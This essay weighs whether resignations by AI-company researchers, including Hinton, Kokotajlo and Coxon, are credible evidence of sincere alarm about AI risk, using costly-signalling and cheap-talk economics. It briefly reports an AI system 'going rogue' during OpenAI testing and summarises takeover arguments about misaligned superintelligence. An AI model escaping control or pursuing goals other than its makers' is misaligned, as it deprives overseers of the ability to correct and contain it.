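# Resigning from an AI company to warn about AI: how much the cost of leaving should count as evidence

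## Researchers who left AI companies and warned the public

Since 2023 several researchers have resigned from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence and then warned the public that the technology is dangerous. Some gave up money to do it. The most famous recent example is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building an AI model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had quit. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he said this could happen by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), staff there had to stay six months before they owned any of their promised shares, so he left with none.

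If a newspaper columnist who had never worked in AI had posted the same sentence that morning, most readers would presumably have given it less weight than Coxon's. Part of the reason is that Coxon had worked on the models. The rest is that he gave up shares, and it is much less obvious how much that alone should count. Economists would call his resignation a costly signal, an act that reveals a person's beliefs or qualities because it would cost anyone who lacked them more than it was worth. The columnist's post would be cheap talk, which costs the speaker nothing, sincere or not. Giving up shares makes it harder to believe that Coxon was putting on an act, but it is less clear whether it should change anyone's estimate of the danger itself. One complication is that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said much the same thing without resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic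 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported his public reply that Coxon was correct.

### The companies and the danger

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI models of their day. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Here, a "leaver" is someone who resigns from a frontier AI company and then speaks publicly about AI.

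People use "AI risk" for anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Coxon meant the latter. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team less than two weeks before Coxon, summarized the reasoning in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). The companies want AI that can do AI research and so improve its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that works, progress that is already fast may become uncontrollable and lead to superintelligence, a system much smarter than any human. Such a system may have goals that differ from those of its makers, who have no reliable way to constrain it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values, but any company that slows down to work on this falls behind its rivals, so all of them underinvest in safety.

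Many people would dispute at least one step of the argument, especially the inference that humanity would not survive an AI system with the wrong goals. But someone who sincerely accepts the argument, or something close to it, is alarmed in the sense that matters here, meaning that they believe AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Nolan compared this with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These numbers are less alike than they look, because the survey's questions set no deadline and Hubinger was talking about ten years. All of them are personal judgements, and nobody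 has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

### Pay in shares, and promises on leaving

Young technology companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options to buy shares, or contractual units whose value rises and falls with the company's. At a frontier AI company, equity can be worth far more than the salary. When Coxon quit, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion.

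Employees earn their equity over time. The portion they have already earned is called vested equity, and they lose the unvested rest if they leave. Most companies also set a vesting cliff, a minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. A common arrangement at American technology companies is vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. Under those terms, the first 1,200 shares of a 4,800-share grant vest after twelve months and another 100 vest each month after that, so someone who quits after eleven months gets none. Coxon's cliff at Anthropic was six months after his first day, and he resigned two months before reaching it.

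People who quit keep their vested equity, so they still gain if their old employer prospers. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so publicly attacking both companies could also cost him money.

Researchers who leave may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say. A confidentiality clause protects a company's secrets, such as its training methods or the results of unreleased tests. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. An engineer who has signed only the confidentiality clause may publish an essay calling her old employer reckless, provided she leaves out the internal test results that convinced her. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, she may not publish the essay even if every fact in it comes from newspapers. The Center for AI Policy,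 an advocacy group, complained in 2024 that OpenAI's strict non-disparagement terms put departing employees' vested equity, pay they had already earned, at stake. Silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a person who leaves quietly may have no complaint or may have signed a contract that bars them from voicing it.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

These are the best-known departures since May 2023, with the reason each person gave in public. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

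| Date | Person | Employer and role | Stated reason | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google; senior AI researcher | To speak freely about AI's dangers | No new employer; public speaking |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI; governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
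| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI; co-founder and chief scientist | No public complaint about safety | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI; head of alignment | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI; senior adviser for AGI readiness | Independence and freedom to publish | Non-profit work on AI policy |
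| Late 2024 (public in January 2025) | Steven Adler | OpenAI; safety lead | The race to AGI | Independent writing on AI |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic; head of Safeguards Research | Personal values; a world in several crises at once | Poetry |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI; research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI; head of robotics | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Unclear |
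| August 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic; safety researcher | Risk of catastrophe; need for outside checks | METR, which evaluates AI systems independently |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic; pretraining researcher | Risk of catastrophe; a reckless race | Out of the industry |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI; led transparency work on the safety team | A culture of trial and error | Unclear |

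Hinton, Kokotajlo, Adler, Benton and Coxon all warned of catastrophe, but they did not all blame the same thing. Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, did not single it out for criticism when he announced his exit on 27 January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He said that no company had solved alignment, and that even one that wanted to go carefully would face rivals who could cut corners to catch up. He also said that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace, and that he would miss many parts of the job. Coxon accused both his employers by name, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what pressure would make the company do later.

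Leike and Robinson made a different accusation, about how one company was already behaving. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Robinson's case, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, is more detailed. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, had helped to draft its preparedness framework (the company's rules for handling severe risks) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (Reuters, 2026) summarises his argument. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they turn up. Robinson thinks that this method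 served the company well but is no longer good enough.

Coxon's alternative model is the nuclear power plant. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that this means layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster. Coxon pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop one of its own systems from going rogue during testing. A company spokesperson answered that OpenAI does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down. Outsiders could in principle settle this dispute by looking at what OpenAI did before each launch, but they can't check Coxon's forecast that way, at least not in time for the answer to be useful.

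Sharma's letter is the one people most often mistake for a warning specifically about AI. He had led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, and the most widely quoted phrase from his letter was "the world is in peril". But he went on to say that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" and blamed a whole set of interconnected crises. Gizmodo noted that his footnote offered the term "poly-crisis" for these. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) observed that he did not specify why he was leaving. The closest he came to a reason was saying that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". The letter seems sincere, but it contains no claim about what AI will do that reading it could make someone more or less confident in.

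Hitzig resigned two days after Sharma's announcement, in an essay in *The New York Times*, because OpenAI had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* summarised her argument as one about incentives. She said that users had confided in the chatbot on an unprecedented scale. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the answers, but she expected a company that depended on advertising to break such promises eventually, and she compared its path to Facebook's. A reader could fully accept this argument without believing that AI will kill anybody. The same is true of Kalinowski's objections. Fortune reported that she left OpenAI's robotics work in March 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. Her public statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling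 Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*, expressed deep respect for the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pride in what the team had built.

Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry, with more freedom to publish. Hinton had a similar motive, since he left Google to talk about the danger without an employer to consider. Sutskever's departure does not count as a public warning. Nolan noted in 2025 that Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and Sutskever's farewell post in May 2024 expressed confidence that the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may have thought otherwise in private, as he had reportedly been a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023.

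Journalists have tended to group these people together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called Coxon's resignation at least the fifth "safety-motivated exit or mass statement" since 2023. The earlier events on his list include Sutskever's and Sharma's exits and an open letter whose signatories had not resigned. Tech Brew counted four people "loud quitting" in one week of February 2026 and saw a pattern of safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. Only Sharma fits that description. Hitzig was a research scientist who objected to advertising, and the other two were co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI who posted friendly goodbyes, while Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, paired Brundage's exit with a former researcher's allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright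 law. The Center for AI Policy's list of 2024 safety departures from OpenAI includes two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom the company had fired over alleged leaks.

Head counts have a similar weakness. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and he guessed that people were "individually giving up". He was well placed to guess, but few of those who left appear in the table, and a falling head count doesn't show whether they left out of alarm or for a better offer.

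Where people went next is also informative, sometimes more so than what they wrote. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Those choices make sense for someone who thinks OpenAI in particular was the wrong place to build advanced AI, but would be strange for someone who thinks nobody should be building it now. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That fits his complaint, which was against two companies. Benton's move to METR fits his view that the public will never support restraint while it cannot see what the companies are doing.

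Benton had also planned to explain himself "at some point" and did so on 11 September because Coxon's post had appeared that week. As far as the record goes, the two men made separate decisions to leave, but the sudden wave of alarm in September 2026 was partly one post prompting another. Five of the twelve people in the table left over the risk of catastrophe or in order to speak about it. Including Leike and Robinson, who complained that OpenAI took too little care, makes seven.

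## What makes a signal costly

Coxon's readers cannot see whether he believes his own warning. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, because they find out how good a worker is only some time after hiring her. The economics of costly signals began with that problem. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a degree could persuade an employer that an applicant was a good worker, even if she had learned nothing useful for the job.

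Spence's example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Both can get education, and each unit of it costs the weaker worker 1 and the stronger worker a half. Cost here includes effort and misery as well as fees, so the same degree can cost some people less than others.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would get without studying. A stronger worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the stronger workers study, the employer finds that the educated workers are better, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the stronger workers worse off without improving the sorting.

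The sorting depends on education costing the two kinds of worker different amounts. If a unit cost everyone the same, both kinds would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. But a difference in cost isn't always enough. Spence imagined a case where education came only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units would cost the stronger worker 1.5 to gain a raise of 1, so she wouldn't bother, and one unit would cost the weaker worker little enough to copy her.

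Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, give the standard names for these outcomes. In a separating equilibrium each type of person sends a different signal, and in a pooling equilibrium all types send the same one. (In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour.) One of their examples is the used-car warranty. The owner of a good car can promise to pay for four months of repairs because she expects few of them. The owner of a bad car could make the same promise, but he would expect to pay for more repairs.

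Spence used the word "signal" only for characteristics that people can change. He called fixed characteristics indices, and he included a person's past record among them because nobody can alter it. Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore an index. They help readers judge whether he knows the subject, but readers have to rely mainly on his resignation to judge whether he means what he wrote.

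### When quitting separates the alarmed from the rest

Suppose leaving costs a researcher equity worth E. Quitting with a warning also brings her public rewards, R, such as interviews, speaking fees and admiration, whether or not she is sincere. If she is alarmed, she also gains the relief, M, of no longer helping to build something she thinks may kill people. All three are measured in money, so M is the amount she would pay for that relief.

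An unalarmed researcher who quits gains R − E. An alarmed one gains R + M − E. Only the alarmed leave if the first figure is negative and the second positive, which happens when

R < E < R + M.

Three invented cases show how this works.

| Equity lost (E) | Public rewards (R) | Relief (M) | Unalarmed person's gain | Alarmed person's gain | Who resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.5 million | $3 million | −$1.5 million | +$1.5 million | Only the alarmed |
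| $2 million | $2.5 million | $3 million | +$0.5 million | +$3.5 million | Both |
| $4 million | $0.5 million | $3 million | −$3.5 million | −$0.5 million | Neither |

Resigning means giving up $2 million in both of the top two rows, but an audience learns something from a resignation only in the top row. In the second row, the public rewards are larger, so an unalarmed researcher can profit by pretending to be alarmed. In the bottom row, the sacrifice is $4 million and the audience again learns nothing, because nobody resigns. The alarmed researcher in that row is as frightened as in the others but stays in her job, so a lack of resignations doesn't show that the staff are calm.

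A reader therefore needs to know what the person moved on to, as well as how much money they gave up. A headline saying that someone gave up $2 million provides only the amount.

The alarmed researcher in the top row also comes out $1.5 million ahead by her own reckoning. Biologists have argued for decades over whether a signal like that can be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is an honest advertisement because it is a handicap, and he later extended the idea to all honest signals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that this is wrong. Signals can stay honest because faking costs more for some animals than for others, or because the benefits differ, and neither requires the honest animal to suffer. In the resignation model the benefits differ, since everyone who leaves loses the same E but only the alarmed get M. *Honesty in signalling games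 is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit her. So a leaver doesn't undermine her warning by saying she has never been happier. The strength of her resignation as evidence depends on whether someone who didn't believe the warning would have been better off staying.

### How the separation fails

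R depends on what audiences believe, so it can change. In Spence's job market, employers see how their hires perform and adjust the wages they offer to the next batch, so they would eventually find out if they were overpaying for degrees. Audiences for AI warnings could similarly raise R too far, by rewarding each leaver a little more than the last until it became worthwhile to fake sincerity. But they would have a much harder time finding out, because they can't directly observe whether a leaver was sincere. The closest evidence is what leavers do next, which can take years to become clear and is often ambiguous even then.

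M is also a problem, because the model wrongly assumes that only alarmed people are relieved to go. People also leave because they are exhausted, dislike their manager, or want to live nearer their parents. Take a researcher who is not alarmed but so worn out that she would give up $2 million in equity to stop working. Since she is leaving anyway, adding a warning to her farewell post might lose her only a few friendships and some job offers, and the public rewards might make up for that. Her lost equity is good evidence that she wanted to leave, but poor evidence of why. The useful figure for judging her warning is how much more it cost her to leave with one than to leave quietly. That difference could be large under a strict non-disparagement clause and close to nothing without one.

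A worse failure occurs when the insincere have more to gain than the sincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem in a different setting, where the United States is trying to convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One idea is to accept some large cost up front as proof of good intentions. But an aggressive America would gain more from its rivals' trust than a restrained America would, because it would also get the chance to dominate them later, so it would willingly accept the same cost and wait.

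The same thing could happen with resignations. Say an unalarmed researcher plans to start a company that will benefit from his reputation for conscience, and he expects the publicity from resigning to be worth $6 million. His alarmed colleague expects to gain $3.5 million from leaving: $0.5 million in public rewards and relief she values at $3 million. If leaving costs $2 million in equity, both resign. If it costs $5 million, only he does. No amount of forfeited equity would make her leave and him stay, so raising the cost makes resignation a worse signal of alarm in this case.

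### Sunk costs, tied hands and the rest

So far the cost has been something that a person loses on the day she quits. Political scientists who study whether governments mean their threats have described other ways to incur a cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or she can tie her hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish her for breaking, which costs her nothing as long as she keeps her word.

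*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by whether they fall now or later and whether they depend on the sender's later conduct. This makes four combinations, of which Fearon had covered two. Quek called the others installment costs, which the sender will bear in the future whatever she does, and reducible costs, which she bears now but can partly recover by keeping her word.

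Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table pairs some of their examples with equivalents for someone leaving an AI company.

| Type | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | CSET's example from AI | Equivalent for a leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Unvested equity lost on quitting |
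| Installment cost | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems | Lower pay in each later year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if she breaks her word | A public commitment to test AI models | Embarrassment if she goes back to a company she called reckless |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping her word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | Retraining for a career that pays off only outside AI |

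CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action where the sender loses something by backing down. This describes tied hands well, but sunk costs are lost whether or not the sender backs down, so the definition doesn't cover all four types of signal CSET lists. Spence's condition, that the signal would not be worth its cost to someone who did not mean it, is the better test for all four.

Fearon thought pure examples of sunk costs were rare, and a resignation also usually combines sunk costs with tied hands. Coxon's forfeited Anthropic shares are a sunk cost. His statement that he was leaving the industry ties his hands a little, since he would look foolish if he took a job at another frontier AI company next spring. Jan Leike had complained only about OpenAI, so he could join Anthropic without looking foolish.

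The mixture of costs matters because people change their minds, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They were writing about governments, where an adversary can believe an assurance today and still doubt that it will outlast the next election, but the problem applies to individuals too. Equity that someone gave up in 2024 is evidence about what she believed then. If she has become less worried since, the money is still gone and an audience would see no difference. Turning down a well-paid job every year is a better guide to her current views, because she gives up the salary again each time. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a signal more credible when the cost was low.

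### What cheap talk can and cannot convey

Most warnings about AI come from people who have given up nothing to make them, but economists don't think that makes the warnings worthless. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticised their colleagues for wrongly treating talk sometimes as if it always worked and sometimes as if nobody could ever believe it.

How much a listener can learn from a speaker's words depends largely on how far the two want the same thing. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture *Cheap Talk* describes the extreme case of a speaker who wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is. A lobbyist whose clients profit from every new AI regulation would warn about AI whether it were dangerous or harmless. Listeners should ignore him, and game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium. Babbling is possible in any cheap-talk conversation, even between people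 who largely agree, because a speaker has no reason to choose her words carefully if nobody is listening, and that leaves nobody with a reason to listen.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a speaker knows more than the listener and their interests partly conflict, the speaker can in effect report only a range that contains the truth.

For example, suppose that the danger from a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A researcher knows the value. The public wants a level of precaution that matches it, and the researcher always wants one point more. If the public took her exact numbers at face value, she would report 6 when the truth was 5. Once the public learned to subtract a point, she would add another, and her exact numbers would stop meaning anything.

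She can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 3. If she says "below", the public chooses precautions of 1.5, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", it chooses 6.5. If the danger is 2, she wants precautions of 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she truthfully says "below". If it is 5, she wants 6 and truthfully says "above". At exactly 3 she wants 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the dividing line is at 3. If she wanted precautions three points higher than the public did, no such line would exist and the public would do best to ignore her. The *Cheap Talk* entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics states the general result that more biased experts convey noisier information.

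This is arguably a sensible way to hear Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. A listener who suspects him of leaning a little towards caution, or towards loyalty to Anthropic, can still take from it that he thinks the risk is high. The exact figure deserves less trust. (His reply to Coxon may not have been entirely free, as it was a public statement about his own employer, but it was much cheaper than quitting.)

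### Putting numbers on sincerity

Real people do not sort themselves as neatly as Spence's workers. Some alarmed researchers stay because they have a mortgage or think they can do more good from inside, and occasionally someone who isn't alarmed may quit for the attention. LessWrong's wiki page *Signaling* allows for such exceptions by defining a signal as an action that is "more likely or less costly if the information is true". The "more likely" part of this definition can be used in calculations.

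The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a particular researcher is alarmed. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose a company has 800 research staff, of whom 400 are alarmed about AI and 400 are not. Someone circulates a statement saying that AI could be catastrophic, and 90 percent of the alarmed staff sign it. So do 60 percent of the others, because the statement is mild, their friends have signed and signing costs nothing. That makes 360 alarmed signatories and 240 unalarmed ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, and a randomly chosen signatory has a 60 percent chance of being alarmed, compared with 50 percent for a randomly chosen member of the research staff.

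Now suppose that 5 percent of the alarmed resign with a public warning, and only 0.25 percent of the unalarmed do. Then 20 alarmed people and one unalarmed person resign this way. The ratio of the two rates is 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20, and the chance that a given leaver is alarmed is 20 in 21, or about 95 percent. This is the chance that she believes her warning, not the chance that the warning is correct.

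All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a few things about the calculation are true whatever the real figures are.

The result depends on how many of the staff were already alarmed. If only one in ten were, the same resignation would raise the chance that the employee was alarmed to about 69 percent, and a signature would raise it to about 14 percent.

The result is also very sensitive to its smallest number, the share of unalarmed people who would resign with a warning anyway. If that share were 1 percent rather than 0.25 percent, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5 and the chance from 95 percent to about 83 percent. People who disagree about a leaver's sincerity are mostly disagreeing about this share. The public rewards push it up, and it is the number an outsider is least able to estimate.

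Inaction is also evidence, and here the less costly signal is the more useful one. In the invented company, 95 percent of alarmed staff and 99.75 percent of the others don't resign, so learning that someone has stayed lowers the chance that she is alarmed only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. But only 10 percent of the alarmed decline to sign the statement, against 40 percent of the unalarmed, so learning that someone declined lowers the chance from 50 percent to 20 percent. Resignations therefore give strong evidence about the few people who resign and almost none about everyone else. A widely signed statement gives weak evidence about each signatory and somewhat stronger evidence about those who refused.

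### Signals and cues

Some people want the public to believe them, while others reveal what they think without meaning to. Biologists call the first kind of behavior a signal and the second a cue. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp is useful information for a wolf. The limp is a cue because the deer does not limp in order to inform wolves and gains nothing by informing them. A signal is something the sender does to influence whoever receives it, so a resignation is a signal when it is meant to make people believe something.

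Economists use "signal" more loosely than biologists do. Spence remarked that a student getting a degree "need not think of himself as signaling", and CSET points out that not all signals are intentional. The biologists' distinction is still useful for judging sincerity, because a person who isn't trying to convince anyone has no reason to pretend.

Suppose a researcher resigns without saying anything publicly, forfeits $2 million in equity, and tells her friends that she needs a rest. Eight months later, a journalist obtains the letter she sent to her manager, which said that she could no longer work on something that might end in disaster. To the public, her resignation is a cue. She sought no interviews and got none, so R was zero when she made her decision, and someone in her position who was not alarmed would have lost $2 million for nothing. On this point, her case is stronger than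 that of someone who announces her resignation on X.

It is weaker on another point. Until the letter came out, people could observe only that an employee had left, which happens all the time. If 12 percent of alarmed staff and 10 percent of the others leave quietly in a given year, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 50 percent probability that she was alarmed rises only to about 55 percent. Nearly all the information is in the letter. The letter was also a signal, at least to her manager, because she wanted him to believe it. Perhaps she hoped that the company would change course, or it made a better reason for leaving than the true one. So the journalist's readers have to ask what she stood to gain if her manager believed her, which is probably much less than a public figure gains from an audience of millions.

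They should also ask whether she expected the letter to come out. Letters of this kind do leak, and someone who understood that a discovered confession is more convincing than an announced one could write hers for a journalist to find. The letter would then be a signal made to look like a cue. This plan seems unlikely, since she would have to wait a long time and nobody might ever look, but it becomes less far-fetched as more people are celebrated for leaving.

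An exit can also change from a cue into a signal. In the weeks between Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic and his essay about it, his absence was a faint cue to anyone who noticed it. In the essay, he gave a reason for leaving to an audience he could try to persuade.

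## What Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

A researcher who resigns and then warns the public gives up some things by leaving and others by speaking, though headlines tend to report a single sum. She loses her salary and unvested equity whatever she does next. By speaking, she also gives up whatever she could have kept by leaving quietly, such as vested equity that her employer threatens to cancel, or the goodwill of the next AI company she applies to.

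The difference matters because some people would leave whatever they think of AI, like the worn-out researcher who would give up $2 million just to stop working. If they also warn about AI when they leave, the money they lose isn't evidence for the warning.

If someone would have left the company anyway, only what they gave up by speaking out is evidence about the warning. Otherwise, what they gave up by leaving is evidence too.

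Leaving also usually costs less than it appears to. Unvested equity is pay for work the employee has not done yet, and someone who gives it up can spend that time working for another employer. Quartz reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation came to $1.5 million per employee in 2025, several times what Alphabet or Meta disclosed before they went public. A researcher who leaves for a university gives up most of that every year, while one who moves to a rival on similar terms loses very little. Founding a company may pay better than either. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who was fielding heavy interest in a company that was one day old and had no name yet.

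### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton's departure is the most famous of the three, and he almost certainly gave up the least. On 1 May 2023, aged 75, he confirmed that he had left Google. In a tweet that CNN quoted, he said he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* reported that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business and quoted him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Anyone reading those statements would conclude that he gave up his job to warn people.

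Hinton has since qualified the account that he left Google to speak freely. When Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, asked what he had most wanted to say when he left, Hinton replied that he had always planned to retire at 75. "So I was leaving Google anyway," he said, adding that he had timed his exit so that he could talk to *The New York Times* on 1 May.

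Hinton's later version is probably the more accurate one. It makes him look less brave, so he had little reason to invent it, and it fits what he said at the time. In a 2023 interview with The Spectator he called his reasons for leaving "complicated" and began with his age. Google also described his departure as a retirement. The tweet could still be true, since he did want to speak and his job limited what he could say, but he would have left soon anyway.

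On that account, Hinton gave up very little. He worked part-time, and Fortune (2023) noted that he had joined Google in 2013 when it bought the company he had founded with two of his students for $44 million. His Google salary in 2023 is not public, but if he retired when he had always meant to, he lost no salary he was counting on. He doesn't seem to have lost much by speaking out either. He was not attacking Google, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded by thanking him for "a decade of contributions".

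He also had less to gain than an unknown researcher would have. He had already shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the Nobel Prize in Physics he won in 2024 was for research done decades earlier. But leaving gave him more time and more freedom. At 77 he told Zhao that he was too old for research and now saw warning people as his mission.

Leaving Google still made Hinton more credible, regardless of what he gave up. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he said there were good things about Google that he wanted to talk about, and that his comments would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore". A Google executive has a reason to praise Google whether or not it deserves praise, so listeners learn more from his praise after he has left. His warnings also became more believable, because an employee might play down a danger to protect the business.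 Retirement removed that conflict of interest, and would have done so even if Google had given him a large bonus when he left.

Resigning did not remove every conflict of interest for Hinton. MIT Technology Review reported that he was not selling his investment in AI, despite thinking it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. That investment might have lost value if governments had acted on his warnings, which counts slightly in his favour. Keeping it doesn't show that he wasn't frightened, because selling would have made nobody safer, and shares in companies that build a dangerous technology may do well until the danger arrives.

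Hinton's public change of mind is better evidence of his sincerity than his resignation, and it would count even if he hadn't resigned. CNN recalled a 2021 speech in India in which he said he was much more worried about autonomous weapons than about robots taking over, which he thought was a very long way off. Two years later he said that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He changed his mind even though he had spent his career on neural networks and had an obvious interest in thinking well of them.

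### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who risked losing money to speak freely. He had worked on governance at OpenAI for about two years when he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo could have resigned and kept his equity by signing, but he refused.

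In simeon_c's LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he had passed up was hard to value but was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this left the family with $15 of every $100. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family's other assets came to roughly $350,000.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, although accounts like TIME's, which said that the clause "would have cost him" the $2 million, can give the impression that he lost it. In May 2024, after journalists had published the terms and OpenAI's staff had protested, the company reversed its policy. "We have not and never will take away vested equity," it said in a statement that Quartz reported, and it added that this covered people who had not signed. By the end of that month Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had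 his. A year later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described his refusal as a leap that "ended up working out better than I expected". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast, said that he had risked giving up millions, which is more accurate than saying that he forfeited them.

The evidence for his sincerity, though, depends on what he expected to lose when he decided. Someone who was sure that OpenAI was bluffing would have expected to lose nothing, but Kokotajlo evidently wasn't sure. In his LessWrong comments he referred to "the equity I gave up", in the past tense, and on the podcast he said he had been afraid throughout, especially of breaking the law and getting sued. Even if he had thought there was only a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss would have been more than 40 percent of everything his family owned.

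What the refusal is evidence *of* is a harder question. He told the forum that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". His refusal was therefore not a warning, or not at that point. It shows that he was prepared to pay a great deal for the freedom to criticise the company, which suggests he thought he might well need it. It is weaker evidence that he was alarmed about AI, because someone with a grudge or a strong dislike of gagging clauses might have refused too. By the time he was warning the public in detail, OpenAI had dropped its threat and speaking cost him much less. (He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was never free to say everything.)

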